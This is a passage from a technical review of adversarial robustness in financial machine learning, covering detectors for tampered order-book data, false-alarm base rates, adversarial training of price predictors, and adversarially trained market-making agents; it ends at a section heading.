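An unsupervised detector also has to distinguish an attack from a change in the market. *Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2026) describes a system that removes statistical outliers from order-book data but keeps sudden changes in volatility and trading activity, because these are real market behaviour. The distinction can be impossible to make. *How to spot outliers* (2026) tested a detector by adding artificial errors to a financial firm's data, but left values of the wrong scale and sudden zeros out of the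 tests on daily profit-and-loss records, because these errors looked just like the normal behaviour of such volatile data.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as a correct answer

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack is closely linked to predicting correctly in spite of it, although detection may seem much easier.

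Some models can reject an input as suspicious instead of answering. Such a model is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a genuine input $x$ if it answers correctly on $x$ and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either answers correctly or rejects it. Tramèr showed how to turn this model into one that never rejects and still answers correctly after any change to $x$ of up to $\epsilon/2$.

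Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ into $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the original model accepts $\hat{x}$, the new model uses the original's answer. If not, the new model searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the original accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ is that close. Any input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$, so the original model's answer to it is correct.

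The search would take far too long to be a practical defence, but the theorem helps check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors for images. Twelve of them, if they worked as claimed, would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy against attacks of a size at which the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

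For a trading model, a detector that caught every harmful change of up to 3.6 cents per price would imply a way to forecast just as well despite any change of up to 1.8 cents, so claims to have built such a detector deserve close scrutiny.

But the theorem does not make detection impossible, and a detector that copes with changes twice as large is a real improvement. The theorem concerns every possible change up to a given size, whereas the detectors in the 2021 test had to recognise only one, which the defender already knew, so the theorem can't explain their failure. It also doesn't cover a defender with outside information, such as a second data feed. And it assumes that distance is the same in both directions, which is a poor fit for an attacker who can add orders to the book but can't remove other people's.

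### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

In the 2021 test, one window in ten was under attack. Real attacks are probably much rarer, and this greatly changes what an alarm means. If a share $p$ of inputs is under attack, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

The table applies this to a fairly good detector, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

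| Inputs under attack | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.0056% | 51 | 49,997 | 0.1% |

The last row uses a real figure. DeLise studied a month of order-book data for one futures contract on a Montreal exchange, which contained 293 confirmed cases of fraud in 5,220,091 updates. The true number of cases may be higher because the remaining updates were unlabelled.

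If 0.1% of inputs are manipulated, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be real, which is less than a fiftieth of the rate in the table.

False alarms matter most if a person has to investigate them. A system that checks one stock once a minute would produce about 20 false alarms a day, and one that checks 500 stocks would produce nearly 10,000. If each alarm only makes the system skip a trade, the firm would miss about 5% of its opportunities, which might be tolerable. It would lose more if the detector tended to flag turbulent periods, when the firm may have the most to gain or the most urgent need to sell.

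Long attacks are easier to catch than short ones because the firm can combine alarms. Suppose it checks ten separate 25-minute windows, which takes just over four hours, and stops trading if at least five raise an alarm. If false alarms were independent, an unmanipulated feed would trigger this rule in about one in 16,000 such checks, while a constantly manipulated feed would almost always trigger it. In practice, the rule would work less well because false alarms would cluster in volatile markets. It also doesn't protect against misleading orders that disappear within seconds.

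### Detectors for order-book data

Researchers have built many anomaly detectors for market data, but the ones described here are meant to detect spoofing, bad data or market stress, not perturbations designed to fool a forecasting model. Most of the anomalies used are also artificial. Sobakinskikh and Bilokon (2026), in *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs*, note that no public financial market dataset has labelled anomalies.

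*Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* reports one of the stronger results. The researchers inserted artificial spoofing across five price levels into a day of Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. Their best detector caught 95% of the manipulated orders, and 40% of its alarms were real. Two standard detectors applied to the raw data caught 70% to 74%, and only 13% to 16% of their alarms were real.

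However, manipulated orders made up 5% of the test data, compared with 0.03% of the detector's training data. The results imply a false positive rate of about 7.5%, so if manipulation were as rare as in the training data, only about one alarm in 260 would be real. The detector was also trained on a few hundred examples of the same kind of artificial spoofing used in the test, and real spoofers may behave differently.

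Sobakinskikh and Bilokon altered random prices in data for five stocks on the Helsinki exchange. Their detector, a small transformer network, was fast, which was their main interest, but not accurate. On validation data it caught 11% of the altered prices, and 21% of its alarms were real. Since about 16% of the prices were altered, random guesses would have been right nearly as often. The same design worked much better on performance data from internet companies, where it caught 63% of anomalies and 95% of its alarms were real. Outliers seem to be unusually hard to detect in market prices.

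This example also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. The transformer labelled 80% of the prices correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 84%.

Zhang, Guo and Feng (2025), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection in High-Frequency Trading Data*, report 93% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.91 on euro–dollar trading data. The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. If it refers to the anomalies, the two figures together imply that anomalies made up at least 30% of the test data. A firm that expects one attack in a thousand inputs can't tell from these figures how many false alarms it would get.

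*Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026) reports a better record on false alarms, but its results come from a simulation and a different task, early warning of market stress. More than 95% of the detector's warnings were correct over a wide range of thresholds, though its coverage of stress episodes fell from 74% to 31% as the thresholds became stricter.

Real examples of manipulation are harder to find. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* flagged suspicious orders in live market data and found that they were rarely placed at the best price. This matches earlier studies of spoofing, but it doesn't prove that any particular order was a spoof.

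DeLise used confirmed fraud cases to compare two detectors. One was unsupervised and packed all its training data around a centre. The other also trained on the confirmed frauds, pushing them away from the centre. On average, frauds scored between 1.5 and 3 times as high as other data, and the detector trained on confirmed frauds did better in every trial. In a plot of the unsupervised detector's results on new data, the frauds lay close to the middle of the ordinary data. Real manipulation may therefore not look unusual to a detector trained without examples of it.

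DeLise compared average scores and ranks, not recall and false positive rates. A higher average for the frauds is encouraging, but if even a small share of the over five million other updates also scored high, they would far outnumber the 293 frauds.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All these results could be worse against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows which defence is in place and looks for a change that fools both the model and the detector.

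In the classic warning from image recognition, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know there was a detector. The second knew how the defender had trained it but had no access to the finished version. The third knew everything about it.

Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. They caught none when the attacker knew everything about them, and evading them only required making the changes about 10% larger. On small colour photographs, the detectors had trouble even with the unaware attacker, and could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of genuine images. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors. Keeping a detector secret wasn't enough either, because attacks built on a similar detector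 also worked on the real one.

Financial research has done little of this kind of testing. Nehemya and colleagues ruled out adaptation from the start, and their detectors still performed badly. Zeng and colleagues found that many defences for financial AI have been tested only in simplified settings, not under real operating conditions.

Nandi and colleagues ran an adaptive test in a simulated market, but they tested surveillance tools that watch for misconduct by traders, not a detector that protects a trading model. An automated search found strategies that profited from misleading orders without triggering a set of fixed rules in any of 2,400 test sessions. A detector trained on similar strategies flagged all 2,400 sessions, but it also flagged 15 of 100 honest sessions by a large market maker. When the search had to avoid the fixed rules, the trained detector and a third check, it found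 no strategy that evaded all three. The researchers caution that the detector had been trained on strategies of the same family, and that it could be less effective against an attacker who traded differently.

No published study seems to have run an adaptive attack on a detector that guards a trading model's inputs. The attack might be harder than with images, because a universal perturbation would have to both evade the detector and control the forecast on future prices that the attacker has not seen. But ordinary price noise would help hide the attack.

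## Does training on attacked data make a price predictor robust?

Adversarial training changes the model itself rather than adding a filter or detector. During training, the firm attacks its own model, shows it the altered inputs with their correct labels, and adjusts it until it gets more of them right. Unlike a separate detector, this doesn't slow the system down when it trades. It seems to make price predictors somewhat harder to fool, but it can also make them worse at predicting prices, and few studies have tested it against a determined attacker.

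### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model settings, $\theta$, that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong a forecast is. Adversarial training adds an imaginary attacker who makes each loss as large as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

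Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ price windows, $y_i$ is what the price did next, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change, which can't be larger than $\epsilon$. Training minimizes the model's average loss when an attacker alters every example in the most harmful way $\epsilon$ allows. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) describes a closely related problem as a two-player game.

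A tiny model shows how one training step works. It multiplies two recent price changes, in cents, by weights of 0.1 and 0.5, then adds the results to get a score. It forecasts a rise if the score is positive. In one training example, the changes were +6 and +1, and the price then rose. When the price rises, the loss is 1 minus the score, or zero if the score is above 1. The attacker can change each input by up to 2 cents.

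| Stage | Weights | Inputs | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine example | 0.10 and 0.50 | +6 and +1 | 1.10 | 0 |
| After the attack | 0.10 and 0.50 | +4 and −1 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| After the update | 0.18 and 0.48 | +4 and −1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Ordinary training would not change the weights on this example, because the loss is already zero. But both weights are positive, so the attacker lowers both inputs by 2 cents and the model wrongly forecasts a fall. Training on these altered inputs then changes each weight by 0.02 times its altered input, which corrects the forecast under attack.

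The model now relies more on the 6-cent move, which the attacker can shrink but not reverse, and less on the 1-cent move, which the attacker can reverse. Over many such steps, it becomes more robust but also learns to ignore small clues that may be genuine.

The model in this example is linear, so a single calculation finds the worst change. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so a strong attack takes many small steps, recalculating the most harmful direction each time and trimming the total change to stay within the cap. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, compared one-step and many-step attacks on three networks that forecast Google's share price. A one-step attack raised the typical forecast error by 13% to 16%, while a 200-step attack with the same cap raised it by 27% to 35%. A model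 trained only against one-step attacks may therefore be poorly prepared for stronger ones. Training against ten-step attacks takes roughly ten times as much computing as ordinary training, but the firm can do this before it starts trading.

### The 2021 retraining test

Nehemya and colleagues tried a simpler version on the networks from their feed-tampering experiment. They added their universal perturbation to some of the price windows, kept the correct labels, and retrained the networks. The more attacked windows they included, the worse the networks became at forecasting genuine prices. The table shows the results when attacked windows made up 40% of the retraining data.

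| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted fooling rate on attacked data | Over 90% | About 70% | 50% |
| Directional accuracy on genuine data | Almost 70% | Just under 60% | 50% |

The study's conclusion that making the model more robust is "unsuitable for this domain" seems too strong. Half the test windows came before a rise, so even a perfect model would have a targeted fooling rate of 50%. Relative to that baseline, retraining removed about half of the attacker's gain. It also removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, which is a serious drawback, especially for a firm that is rarely attacked.

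Some of the improvement may not be real resistance, though. A model that guessed at random would also have a targeted fooling rate of 50%, so the rate can fall because the model has become worse at predicting overall. Nehemya and colleagues suspected that their retrained networks were partly guessing. The study doesn't report how often the networks were right on attacked data, which would be the useful figure here.

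The test was also easier for the defender because it used the same perturbation the networks had trained on. A real attacker could build a new one against the retrained network, and the fooling rate would probably rise again. Full min-max training recalculates the attack as the model changes, so it might protect better against a new perturbation, but it might also reduce accuracy even more.

One possible reason that learning to ignore one tiny perturbation does so much damage is that a universal perturbation pushes every window in the direction that makes the network predict a rise. If the network is roughly linear, its forecasts depend on that same direction, so it can't ignore the perturbation without losing some of the information it uses to forecast.

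### A study in which forecasts improved

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, found the opposite effect on accuracy. They trained a recurrent network on two sets of US stocks to predict whether a stock would rise or fall the next day. The network condensed recent prices into a short list of numbers, then multiplied these by weights to get a score. The researchers altered this list instead of the prices, which was much quicker to do. For comparison, they also trained a version with random noise added to its inputs.

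| Training method | Accuracy, 88 stocks | Accuracy, 50 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.90% | 51.94% |
| With random noise | 55.08% | 52.43% |
| Adversarial | 57.20% | 53.05% |

The gains over ordinary training were 2.3 and 1.1 percentage points. Gains this size are useful in stock forecasting, but the ordinary network's accuracy varied by about 0.7 points between training runs, so the smaller gain is less certain. The test on 88 stocks also covered only three months.

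The mathematics suggests why accuracy improved. The last stage of the network is linear, so the worst change of length $\epsilon$ to the condensed list lowers the score for the correct answer by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the overall length of the weights. If $s$ is the score and $y$ is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, the loss on an altered example is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1-ys+\epsilon\|w\|\big),$$

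while the ordinary loss is $\max(0,\,1-ys)$. Adversarial training therefore makes the network aim for a wider safety margin and discourages large weights. This is a form of regularisation, a restraint that helps stop a model from memorising accidents in its training data.

During ordinary training, the loss of Feng and colleagues' network kept falling on the training data but didn't improve on new data, so the network needed some regularisation. Nehemya and colleagues' networks were about as accurate on new data as on their training data, so there was little overfitting for regularisation to correct.

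The two findings are therefore compatible. Small changes to a network's internal numbers can improve an overfitted model, while making a model resist a perturbation that controls over 90% of forecasts may deprive it of information it needs. Feng and colleagues found that attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy more than four times as much, in relative terms, as the adversarially trained network's. But these attacks also altered the condensed list, which an outsider can't reach directly, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform on false prices.

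### Results outside stock forecasting

Adversarial training has worked better in some other kinds of forecasting. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, trained a network to forecast ten related series at once, such as electricity use by different customers. Their attacker spoiled the forecast for one or two series by altering the history of the others. A similar attack in finance would distort the forecast for one stock by moving the prices of related stocks.

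The researchers' main defence used a second network as the attacker. They alternated between training the attacker to cause the largest errors it could and training the forecaster to reduce those errors. They compared this with adding random noise to the training data. The table gives the average forecast error, where lower is better.

| Data | No defence | Random noise in training | Training against an attacker |
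|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, all other series open to attack | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, all other series open to attack | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.750 |

On the traffic data, the defended model made smaller errors under attack than the undefended model made without one. On the electricity data, the defence reduced the error under attack by only 9%. Against a different attack, which randomly varied which series it altered, about three at a time, the defence raised the electricity forecast error from 0.725 to 0.808. Randomised smoothing, which averages forecasts over many noisy copies of an input, gave results similar to those for random noise in most of these tests.

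Both kinds of training also reduced errors when there was no attack, so making a model robust doesn't always make it less accurate. However, Liu and colleagues did not test stock prices, and traffic and electricity use have strong daily patterns that make them much easier to forecast than stock prices.

Adversarial training has had some success in hedging, in which a firm that has sold an option trades the underlying shares to limit its possible loss. He et al. found that adversarially trained hedging models generally did better than ordinary ones on new data. In *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, Schneider, Looser et al. (2026) tested a version in which the imaginary attacker could alter past price paths and give more weight to the most harmful ones. In a simulated market that kept changing, this reduced the average loss in the worst cases by 19% but raised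 the average loss over all cases by about 1%.

The results were more mixed when Schneider and colleagues simulated prices using models fitted to five real US stocks. The combined method lowered risk in six of ten comparisons with ordinary training and made no difference in three. These tests simulated changing markets, not deliberate tampering with data. Hedging is also easier than price prediction in one way, because a hedging model mainly has to limit losses whichever way the price moves. A price predictor has to find a faint sign of the direction, which adversarial training may teach it to ignore.

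Luszczynski's 2025 study of slope-based attacks did not include adversarial training of the stock-forecasting model. The model uses 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20, and Luszczynski considered it infeasible to create a separate file for each overlapping window. This obstacle comes from the software set-up, not the defence. Ten years of daily prices for 360 stocks contain roughly 860,000 such windows, which would take up less than half a gigabyte. A program could also create the attacked windows during training without storing them. Luszczynski acknowledges that the test is still worth running. The detector used instead was right only 52% to 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

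### Why a small edge is hard to protect

A price predictor may combine many faint clues, each of little use alone. Suppose a model has one fairly strong clue and 100 faint ones, all with independent, normally distributed noise. The strong clue alone gives 55% accuracy, and all 101 together give 67%. An attacker can shift every clue by up to a twentieth of its typical noise, which is slightly more than the average signal in each faint clue.

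| Model | Accuracy on genuine data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 101 clues | 67% | 48% |
| Uses only the strong clue | 55% | 53% |

In this example, the best possible model against the attack ignores all 100 faint clues and loses 12 of its 17 points of advantage over guessing. A better training method wouldn't help, because the attacker can erase the information in the faint clues. On an easier task, with a few strong clues, the model would lose much less of its advantage. Real market data are more complicated, but the example shows why the same defence can work well for traffic and badly for share prices.

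Market data causes another problem because its labels are partly random. If the best possible model is right 55% of the time, 45% of its training examples contradict the pattern it should learn. Ordinary training can average these out, given enough data. Adversarial training makes this harder because it requires the same answer for every altered version of an example within the cap. Suppose two similar price windows came before opposite moves. If the same altered window is within the cap for both, the model would have to forecast both a rise and a fall for it. A large network may memorise the exceptions, which can create small regions close to genuine inputs where its forecasts are wrong and an attacker can exploit them.

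Researchers often reduce this problem by leaving out small price moves. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, notes that next-day direction can be almost impossible to learn when many moves are close to zero, so Ma's study of Shanghai gold prices left out days with moves below a threshold, such as 0.8%. Feng and colleagues similarly left out daily moves between −0.5% and +0.55%. This gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier than real trading, where nobody knows in advance whether tomorrow's move will be large. Cleaner labels also don't make an ordinary model robust. Ma's models, which used price data turned into images, still performed much worse when an attacker changed each pixel by no more than one brightness level out of 255.

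A robust model may also need much more data. With $n$ independent forecasts, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. To show that an advantage of $e$ over guessing is at least two standard errors above zero, a firm therefore needs about

$$n = \frac{1}{e^2}$$

forecasts. An advantage of 17 percentage points takes about 35 forecasts to confirm, while an advantage of 3 points takes about 1,100. Learning a pattern takes more data than confirming it, but the requirement grows in roughly the same way. If adversarial training halves a model's advantage, as in the 2021 test, the firm needs about four times as much data to learn or check what remains.

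For a daily forecast of one stock, 1,100 examples cover more than four years, and 4,400 cover nearly 18. Patterns from that long ago may no longer hold. A model that forecasts five minutes ahead could collect 4,400 separate examples in less than three months, although they wouldn't be fully independent. The shortage of data is therefore a stronger objection for slow trading models than for fast ones. A firm can also train on many stocks at once, but their prices tend to move together, so each added stock provides less new information than an independent one would.

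Schneider and colleagues put this conflict between more data and newer data into a formula. They give each past example a weight $w_n$, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the effective number of examples as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

If all examples have equal weight, the effective sample size is the number of examples. Giving recent examples more weight lowers it, so chance errors matter more, but the data are then more like the market the model will face next. The best balance depends on how fast the market changes. In the simulated market, favouring recent data reduced the worst-case losses of ordinary training by about 3%, compared with 19% for adversarial training. The gain from adversarial training therefore did not depend on choosing the right period of history, at least in this simulation.

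### Simple models and apparent robustness

A firm could also choose a type of model that is harder to fool. Goldblum and colleagues compared a linear model, a multi-layer network and a recurrent network in their order-book experiment. The direct attacks in the table used hindsight that a real attacker would not have. The last two columns show the share of eligible Ford forecasts that fixed perturbations, made without hindsight, changed to the attacker's choice.

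| Model | Ford accuracy, before and after direct attack | General Electric accuracy, before and after direct attack | Fooled by perturbation built on linear model | Fooled by perturbation built on multi-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% → 16.7% | 36.4% → 19.5% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Multi-layer | 36.6% → 7.2% | 36.9% → 9.9% | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent | 36.4% → 21.8% | 35.7% → 20.6% | 31.2% | 40.5% |

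The linear model was clearly harder to fool than the multi-layer network. Even a perturbation built on the linear model itself changed only 9.5% of its eligible forecasts. On Ford, the linear model was 1.9 points less accurate than the multi-layer network, a gap of more than half that network's advantage over guessing. On General Electric, the gap was only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance, and the linear model was more accurate than the recurrent network. So a simpler model can sometimes provide some robustness with little loss of accuracy. It isn't a complete defence, because direct attacks still pushed the linear model's accuracy far below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

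The recurrent network only looks robust, probably because of the gradient masking described earlier. Direct attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each input changed slightly. These attacks fail if the gradient is close to zero or points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker.

For example, if a model rounds its input prices, a very small change to them almost never affects its forecast, so the gradient is zero, but a larger change can still cross a rounding boundary and reverse the forecast. In the recurrent network, the likely cause is the length of the sequence. The gradient is calculated by working backwards through 6,000 numbers, and it can fade or become distorted on the way.

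Adversarial training can cause gradient masking too, particularly when it uses one-step attacks. A network can reduce its training loss by changing its outputs near each training example so that a one-step attack changes the input in the wrong direction. It will then look robust if the firm tests it with the same attack, but many-step attacks may still fool it.

A firm can check for this by attacking the trained model with many small steps and with perturbations built using other models. If the perturbations from other models work better than direct attacks, the model is probably masking its gradients. The firm can also keep raising the limit on perturbation size. With a high enough limit, an attacker could replace any price window with any other, so a direct attack that still fails suggests that the test is too weak to show whether the model is robust.

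## Can a trading agent be trained against a simulated opponent?

A trading agent decides what to do, unlike a price predictor, which only makes forecasts. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a reward such as profit, and gradually favour the actions that earn more. An untrained agent makes many bad trades, so developers usually start training in a simulated market, as Patel (2021) explains in *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm*, a study of trading bots for an energy market.

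In a simulator, a developer can train a second agent to make the trading agent lose money. The trading agent then learns to take fewer risks, and in the best-known study it gave up only about 3% of its profit. But the opponents in this research mostly control the market, for example by making prices fall, and training against them may do little to protect the agent from an attacker who sends false data.

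### Market making as a game

A market maker continually offers to buy and sell, and earns the spread, the difference between its two prices. When it buys more than it sells, it builds up an inventory and takes on inventory risk, the risk that the price falls before it can sell. When it has sold more than it owns, it faces the same risk from a rising price.

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned a standard model of market making into a game. Each trading session has 200 steps. The price starts at 100 and moves at random, typically by about 2 over the session. At each step the market maker chooses how far below the current price to bid and how far above it to ask. A quote at distance $\delta$ from the price trades at a rate of

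$$\lambda = A e^{-k\delta}$$

times per session, where $A$ measures how many orders arrive and $k$ how quickly trade dries up as the quote moves away. In the calm version of the market, $A=140$ and $k=1.5$. A quote 0.7 from the price therefore trades about 49 times and earns 0.7 each time, so the two sides together earn about 69.

The opponent can change $A$, $k$ and the drift, which is the average price change over a session, at every step. It can set the drift anywhere from −5 to +5. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent gains whatever the market maker loses. The opponent sees the market maker's inventory and learned to make the price fall when the market maker holds shares and rise when it is short. With the drift at its limit, this costs the market maker 5 per share over a session, so a constant inventory of ten shares would lose 50, most of a normal session's profit.

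The market maker's best reply is to shift both quotes. When it holds shares, it lowers its bid to buy less and its ask to sell sooner.

### What the training changed

Spooner and Savani tested the trained market makers over 100,000 sessions in the calm market. Variation here means the standard deviation between sessions.

| Training | Average profit | Variation in profit | Variation in final inventory |
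|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market only | 67.0 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| Random market conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 7.1 |
| Opponent controls order arrivals only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Opponent controls drift only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Opponent controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Calm market, small penalty for inventory | 66.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |

Training against the full opponent lowered average profit by 3% and the variation in profit by 44%. Almost all of this effect came from the opponent's control of the drift. An opponent that controlled only order arrivals reduced them, which lowers the market maker's profit without teaching it anything about inventory.

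The market maker in the last row of the table had no opponent, only a small penalty in its reward for holding inventory, yet it got most of the same benefit. The main advantage of training against an opponent is that nobody has to choose the size of the penalty.

Spooner and Savani also tested market makers under random conditions. The variance of profit roughly doubled for those trained only in the calm market and rose by 86% for those trained on random conditions. The market maker trained against an opponent that controlled the drift did better than both groups.

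*Robust Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2023) reproduced the main finding with new code and then let the market maker stop quoting when conditions looked bad. This improved its returns, its risk-adjusted returns, or both. Some of the trained market makers still quoted 99.9% of the time, above the 90% that the London Stock Exchange requires of registered market makers.

### Adding bursts of orders and price impact

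In the 2020 model, orders arrive independently and the market maker's trades don't move the price, whereas in real markets orders tend to come in bursts and trades move prices. Yang and Xu (2026) added both effects in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*. The simulated opponent sets six conditions at the start of each session: the price drift, the number of orders, how quickly trading falls off as quotes move away from the price, how strongly one trade sets off others, how fast these bursts fade, and how far each trade moves the price. They also used a recurrent network to give the market maker a memory of its last 40 observations.

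They tested it in 19 simulated markets and measured the average profit in the worst 10% of sessions. On this measure, the new method beat their version of the 2020 method in all 19 markets and beat training on random conditions in 18. The table shows four of the markets.

| Test market | Random conditions | Version of 2020 method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Rising price | 2.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 |
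| Falling price | 15.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Rising price, few orders, bursts, strong price impact | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the opponent. Yang and Xu did not train a market maker that had the memory but faced random conditions, so the memory could explain much of the improvement. All 19 markets also lay within the range of conditions used to train the new method.

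The comparison is also unreliable because Yang and Xu's market makers had most likely not finished learning. With bursts and price impact switched off, their calm market has the same settings as Spooner and Savani's, where every market maker in the table above earned at least 65 on average. Yang and Xu's best one earned 27.0. The one they trained only in the calm market earned 15.0 there, the lowest of the four, although it should have had the advantage. The study therefore can't show how much robustness reduces earnings in calm markets, and Spooner and Savani's 3% remains the better estimate.

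Yang and Xu's version of the 2020 method lost to training on random conditions in ten of the 19 markets. They blame bursts of orders, frequent trading combined with strong drift, and changes in liquidity. The direction of the price fits the results more closely, because the 2020 method won in all six markets with a rising price and lost in all five with a falling one. The market maker trained on random conditions ended its sessions about 1.5 shares short on average, so it profited when prices fell. That advantage looks more like a quirk of incomplete training than a weakness of the 2020 method. The version tested was also weaker than the original because its opponent chose conditions once per session instead of at every step.

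### An opponent that changes the economy

In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied daily trading rather than market making. They used nine exchange-traded funds, which hold assets such as metals, shares or currencies and trade like shares. They trained a generator to produce artificial price histories that fit 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. The opponent alters the indicators given to the generator so that it produces a harder market for the trading agent.

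The agent can't see what the opponent has changed, so it has to infer the state of the market from recent prices and update its estimate as more arrive, which is the Bayesian part of the method. Each side trains against an average of the other's past strategies, because two agents that react only to each other's latest move can keep cycling through the same strategies.

The researchers tested the agent on real prices from 2021 to 2024 and compared it with a version trained with random noise in place of the opponent. Averaged over the nine funds, training against the opponent raised the annual return from 12.0% to 16.5% and reduced the largest fall in value from 23% to 18%. The return was higher for every fund. However, the noise version's figures for the British pound fund are identical to those of an unrelated method, which may be a copying error.

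These good results on real data suggest that training in difficult artificial markets can reduce overfitting, but nobody was attacking the agent during the test.

### An opponent that improves the simulator

"Adversarial" can also describe training unrelated to resisting attacks. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that generates artificial order-book messages for Alphabet shares. The adversary is a critic, a second network trained to distinguish generated messages from real ones. The generator becomes more realistic because it is trained to produce messages that the critic classifies as real, and no trading agent is involved.

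On 28 days of new data, the training reduced the average error across 21 measures of realism by 17.6%. Continuing the ordinary training with a similar amount of computing made no difference. But the error in the spread between the best bid and the best ask grew by 34%, which matters a great deal to a market maker, whose income is the spread.

A better simulator could still help a defender indirectly by making the practice market more like the real one. But the generated sequences were only 500 messages long, or about two seconds of average trading in this stock. Bismuth and colleagues also say that simulators still need to reproduce how prices respond to new orders, and call this a missing prerequisite for training trading agents in realistic conditions.

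### Wrong assumptions and false observations

Spooner and Savani's opponent and its successors protect against wrong assumptions about the market. If $\Theta$ is the set of conditions the opponent may choose, the training looks for a strategy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{profit}\mid \pi,\theta\big].$$

The agent receives accurate data about the conditions $\theta$, even when they are very unfavorable. An attacker who tampers with a feed changes the data the agent receives without changing the market itself.

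The market makers in Spooner and Savani's paper and in Yang and Xu's had only two inputs, the time and their own inventory. They placed their quotes around a market price that the simulator always reported correctly, so they were never trained on a false price. Suppose the true price is 100 and an attacker makes it appear to be 100.50. A market maker that quotes 0.7 either side of the false price bids 99.80 and asks 101.20. By the formula above, it would buy at a rate of about 104 times per session and sell at a rate of only 23, so its inventory would grow quickly.

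The training might still help by accident. A market maker lowers its quotes as its inventory grows, which partly corrects the false price. One that has learned to keep its inventory small should make that correction sooner. It would still misread the market, but with fewer shares at stake.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (2020), Faghan, Piazza and colleagues attacked two trading agents, both trained by reinforcement learning, by altering their observations. The attacker had full knowledge of both agents but could change only the most recent set of values in each observation. One was a simple agent that used one-minute Russian stock prices and could buy, wait or sell. The other used TensorTrade, an open-source trading framework, and chose among 181 actions.

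When attacks came at every opportunity, the more successful of two methods changed the simple agent's decision in 66% of attempts. Against the TensorTrade agent, each method succeeded only six times in about 240 attempts. The second test was stricter because an attack had to change the type of action, for example from buying to selling. It also used a weakened version of one method. The TensorTrade agent's total reward fell despite the few successful attacks. Delivering unaltered observations one step late also hurt performance.

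Faghan and colleagues did not test any defences. They expect existing risk-aware reinforcement learning to be of limited use against attackers, because it usually deals with accidental market noise.

No published study seems to have trained a trading agent against hostile market conditions and then attacked its observations, or the reverse. The closest is a study by Xia and colleagues, in which one comparison agent trained against an opponent that altered its observations directly. On real prices, this agent earned an average of 8.9% a year, compared with 10.4% for a similar agent trained without the opponent, although its largest fall in value was slightly smaller. This gives an idea of how much such training reduces returns, but the test included no false observations, so it can't show whether the agent had learned to resist them.

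### The limits of the simulator

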